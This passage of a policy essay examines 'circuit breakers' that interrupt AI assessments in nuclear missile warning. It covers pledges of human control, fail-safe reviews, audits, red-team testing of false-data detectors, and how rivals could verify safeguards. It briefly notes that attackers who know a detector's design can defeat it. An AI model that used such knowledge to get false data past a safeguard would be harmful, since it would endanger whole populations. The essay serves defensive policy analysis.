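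The MPs' answers suggest that the automated side might gain an advantage in a confrontation like the one over Estonia. The other side would not cancel that advantage by removing its circuit breaker, because the advantage comes from the rival's apparent inability to back down. It could match the advantage only by giving up control as well, which would leave neither side able to back down.

The side with a breaker would also need to know what sets off the other side's system. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States. In a conventional war, American forces might have bombed Soviet communications without knowing that a reserve post could treat the resulting loss of contact as one of its conditions for nuclear retaliation.

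## Agreements, testing and verification between rivals

A mistaken nuclear launch would hit another country first, so every nuclear-armed state has an interest in its rivals' safeguards as well as its own. So far, governments have promised one another to keep humans in control, which is much vaguer than promising to install a circuit breaker. A stricter promise would need tests to show that the circuit breaker works, and a way for rivals to check the results without learning how to defeat the breaker.

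### Seven promises of human control

Kimball quotes the first six commitments in the table. The seventh comes from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026.

| Commitment | Key words | What the words cover |
|---|---|---|
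| France, Britain and the United States, working paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Information and execution |
| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US law, 2024 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
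| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" | The decision, with general oversight of the systems |
| Russia's report to the nuclear treaty review, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| The American report to the same review, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions | Information and execution |
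| Trump and Xi, November 2026, according to Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of major operations |

A government could launch on a false warning without breaking most of these promises, because the President would still make the decision, officers would carry it out, and people would be involved throughout. The most important word for a circuit breaker is "informing", which appears only in the 2022 paper and the American report of 2026. Under a strict reading, a government would break that promise if it gave the President an AI-written assessment that nobody had checked against the evidence, but under a loose reading, an officer would only have to read the assessment aloud. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments or had so little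 time that they needed AI to keep up.

None of the seven specifies a circuit breaker. They set no condition for interrupting AI output, no time limit and no test, and do not name anyone who could restore the system afterwards. Resolution 80/23 comes closest to requesting a mechanism, because it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a state could publish a paragraph and claim to have complied. The American law is a statement of policy, so it does not require anyone to run a test.

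One promise has also weakened. The 2023 draft of an American-led political declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 wording almost exactly, but the published version left it out. Kimball adds that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put a human in the loop in practice. The review conference that received the Russian and American reports ended without agreement, as the previous two had.

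China's agreement to the 2024 statement was still a real change. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Shanahan treats the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American arms control officials, describes it as only a starting point. Both descriptions are fair, since the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

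### The Trump and Xi talks

The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

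Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent went on television the next day to describe their agreement on military AI. He mentioned safeguards besides human involvement, but AsiaOne reported no details. The Chinese account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article mentions no agreed rule about military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

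Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them for a three-way summit the same day. In their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the text also has no timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

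The November pledge is weak evidence of new restraint because it rests mainly on one American official's description. The incident channel could be more useful if the two governments define an incident. They could start with two cases that matter to a circuit breaker: a fault that takes part of a missile-warning system out of service, and false warning data that appear to come from the other country's networks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

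### Turning the principle into a requirement

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For a circuit breaker, that means writing rules specific enough for a tester to check whether each part was met. For example, if the infrared and radar assessments conflict while both sensors are working, a rule could require the breaker to cut the AI's feed within five seconds and leave both sensors' readings on the screen. Officers who have not seen the AI's answer would then have five minutes to report their own. These times are illustrative.

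A national fail-safe review is one way to find out where such rules are needed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A US review led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reported in 1992, and the Navy later added coded controls to its missile submarines. Submarine officers had long resisted these controls, so an outside review can apparently help overcome military reluctance. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

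AI makes these reviews harder. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. None of these assumptions is safe for a large AI model. A review team would also need experts in both AI and nuclear operations, because the people who build such models generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

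The review should start with an inventory of every AI system that affects a nuclear assessment, including those in neighbouring intelligence and conventional networks. The government could then require a risk assessment before anyone deploys a new system. The assessors would ask what data the AI receives, who reads its output, what happens if it is wrong, and how staff would work without it. They could also set a numerical standard, such as a yearly limit on the risk of accidental launch.

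A single assessment would soon go out of date. If the supplier replaces the model, the new version may fail on cases the old one handled correctly, even if it is better on average. Each replacement should therefore go through the same tests, and so should any change to the model's input data or the breaker's threshold. Officers may find this slow, especially if the new version fixes a known fault. A government could let them use an updated model immediately for training and planning while keeping the tested version in missile warning.

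Auditors would check that staff had carried out the assessment and that the system matched its description. They would need access to the equipment and the incident records, and they should not report to the commander who bought the system. Secrecy makes such audits difficult, but Congress's auditor examined NORAD's warning computers in 1981 and published its findings, including criticisms. An audit of a breaker could produce a secret report with the error rates and a public one stating how many serious faults were found and how many remain unfixed.

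Red-team tests would show how well the breaker works against an intelligent opponent. The testers would try to get false data past it and, separately, to trip it when the data are sound. If they tried only the first, engineers could improve the score by making the breaker trip too easily. Some testers should know exactly how the detector works, because attackers with that knowledge have defeated image detectors almost completely. They should also get another attempt after each repair, since fixing one weakness can create another.

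Organisers can test the people as well as the software by planting faults during exercises without telling the shift. In some exercises, the breaker itself should fail and cut off a correct warning. The organisers would record how long staff took to notice, which evidence they used and whether they restored the AI too soon. Someone should play the President, because warning staff who handle the fault well may still give a confusing briefing.

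Audit findings need consequences, or commanders under pressure to deploy the system may treat them as advice. The simplest rule would be to keep an AI system out of missile warning until it passes, and to remove it if a later test finds a serious fault. That rule is practical only if staff can work without the AI, because otherwise the auditors would be under pressure to pass it.

### What a rival could check

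Arms control has worked best with objects that are large and easy to count. Kimball proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, including empty silos. Each country could check the others mostly by satellite. Satellites cannot show whether a command post has a circuit breaker, and an inspector in the room could not tell by looking whether the software was the approved version. Staff could also replace the software minutes after the inspector left.

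Wiring is easier. Suppose two countries ban any connection between AI warning computers and launch equipment, and each lets inspectors trace the cables at 20 of its 100 sites, chosen at random. If one country has broken the rule at ten sites, the chance that the inspectors find at least one violation is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91) = 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. If it has broken the rule at only one site, the chance falls to 20 per cent. This matters because one forbidden connection could be enough to cause a disaster, whereas one hidden missile would hardly alter the balance between two large arsenals. The inspections would therefore be good at detecting a widespread policy of cheating and poor at finding a single dangerous link. They would also miss any site that the country had not declared.

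Cryptography can help rivals verify software, though only partly. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the string. A government could give its rival the hash of its breaker's software in January without revealing the software. In June, an inspector accepted by both sides could check in a secure room that a file matched the hash. This would show that the government had not altered the file since January, but not that the command post was running it.

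To check the running copy, the inspector would need to connect a measuring device to the command post's computer. The host would fear that the device would be used for spying, and the inspector would fear that the host had rigged it. Specialists in warhead verification face the same problem. Britain and Norway developed a prototype "information barrier", which measures an object's radiation and shows only whether it passes, so that inspectors do not see secret design data. However, software is much easier to change after an inspection than a warhead's radiation. A device that stayed connected would detect later changes, but no government is likely to accept a rival's equipment on its nuclear network.

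| What a government might show | How it could show it | What could help an attacker | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Inspectors trace cables at randomly chosen sites | The layout of command posts | Hidden links and undeclared sites |
| Procedures | Governments exchange written rules | How long officers will wait before acting | Whether leaders would follow the rules |
| Drills | Observers watch staff respond to an induced fault | How quickly staff recover | Whether ordinary crews would do as well |
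| Software | An inspector compares a file with its hash | Weaknesses visible in the code | Which version runs after the visit |
| Detector and threshold | Engineers disclose the design and test results | How to make false data that pass | Performance in a real attack |

### The transparency paradox

A country must reveal something about a safeguard to give a rival reason to trust it, but revealing too much may show the rival how to get around it. *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control*, an article by José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender in the December 2025 issue of Arms Control Today, addresses this problem. Kimball cites it alongside his own proposals to disconnect AI from launch authority and keep it out of target selection.

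Those two proposals suggest that states could reduce the paradox by disclosing the safeguards that still work when an enemy understands them. Knowing that no cable runs from the warning computers to the launch equipment does not help a hacker create one. The same is true of coded locks, which an American defence official, John McNaughton, discussed publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

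The security of a detector of false data depends partly on the enemy not knowing what it looks for. A government could therefore reveal that the detector exists and that outsiders test it, but should keep the design and the threshold secret. The rival would then have to trust the detector, which is the part most likely to fail, without knowing how it works. Selective disclosure can show that AI cannot launch a weapon by itself, but it gives much less assurance that AI will not mislead a person who can launch one.

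Disclosing launch procedures can reassure a rival but also help it plan an attack. Suppose a government announces that staff will not offer the President launch options until radars have had time to detect any incoming missiles. A rival could find this reassuring because a satellite fault would be less likely to trigger a launch. It could also plan to blind the radars and use the extra minutes to destroy silos. A country with submarines at sea can accept the risk of publishing the rule, while one with a few vulnerable missiles might reasonably reveal that it waits, but not for how long.

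Observers could learn more from drills than from documents. They might draw one of 20 faults from a sealed list, so that the host could not rehearse just one case, and watch the staff respond. To protect its secrets, the host could use a mock-up with invented sensor data from a fictional country, but the drill would prove less the more the mock-up differed from the real command post. A selected crew on a special system might perform perfectly even if ordinary shifts would not. Repeated visits with randomly chosen crews would be more convincing, though they would also give the rival a better estimate of how long the staff take to recover from a fault.

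Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, observed that few people in debates about nuclear disarmament ask whether transparency is desirable. For circuit breakers, the answer depends on what transparency is meant to achieve. A rival mainly needs to know that a pause in the warning network is not preparation for an attack, and that silence from one system does not mean the leadership has been killed. Governments could explain both without disclosing any code.

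### Acting alone and acting together

A government can do most of the work on a circuit breaker without another state's cooperation. It can list its AI systems, hold a fail-safe review, keep raw sensor readings available, test its staff and remove software that fails. It can also publish the kind of policy that resolution 80/23 requests. These steps would make a mistaken launch less likely even if no other nuclear-armed state took them.

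Other steps have little value without cooperation. An incident channel needs someone at the other end who understands the message and has authority to reply. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a multilateral expert group on the AI tools in their command systems and how they manage the risks. These reports would be hard to verify, but the experts could compare them from year to year and ask about contradictions. The states might also agree, before a crisis, on what terms such as "human control" mean.

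Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, argues for a treaty in which countries promise not to attack one another's NC3, because no agreement now protects the systems that would let a country see an incoming attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. In it, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, contained a similar promise but has expired.

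A treaty banning attacks on nuclear command and control systems would complement a circuit breaker by giving rivals a reason not to trip it. The ban on cyberattacks would be the hardest part to verify, because a hacker who enters a warning network to spy may leave the same traces as one who intends to disable it. An effective ban would therefore have to cover spying too, and intelligence agencies would probably resist losing that access. A narrower promise not to alter or block warning data would be easier to accept, but a country that found an intruder would still have to guess whether the aim was spying or sabotage.

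Sceptics can object that none of this is worth negotiating. If nobody can verify a breaker, an honest government might slow its own decisions while a dishonest one signs the same agreement and carries on as before. The agreement could even do harm if leaders trusted it and stopped preparing for a rival's mistakes.

The best reply is that a country has little reason to cheat if its circuit breaker requires only a few seconds of attention or some extra staff. Secretly building extra missiles may give it an advantage over its rival, but secretly removing its own breaker makes it more likely to start a war because of a software fault. The rival benefits from the breaker too, so each side has some reason to help the other by sharing test methods or general descriptions of past faults, as long as these do not reveal an unfixed weakness.

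Governments may expect to gain an advantage by breaking some restraints. A government might secretly drop a 30-minute delay to protect its silo missiles, or switch on automatic retaliation to frighten a rival. It might also break a promise to leave another country's warning network alone. Negotiators should therefore concentrate inspections and other checks on these restraints, and accept much weaker proof for safeguards that mainly protect the country that installs them.
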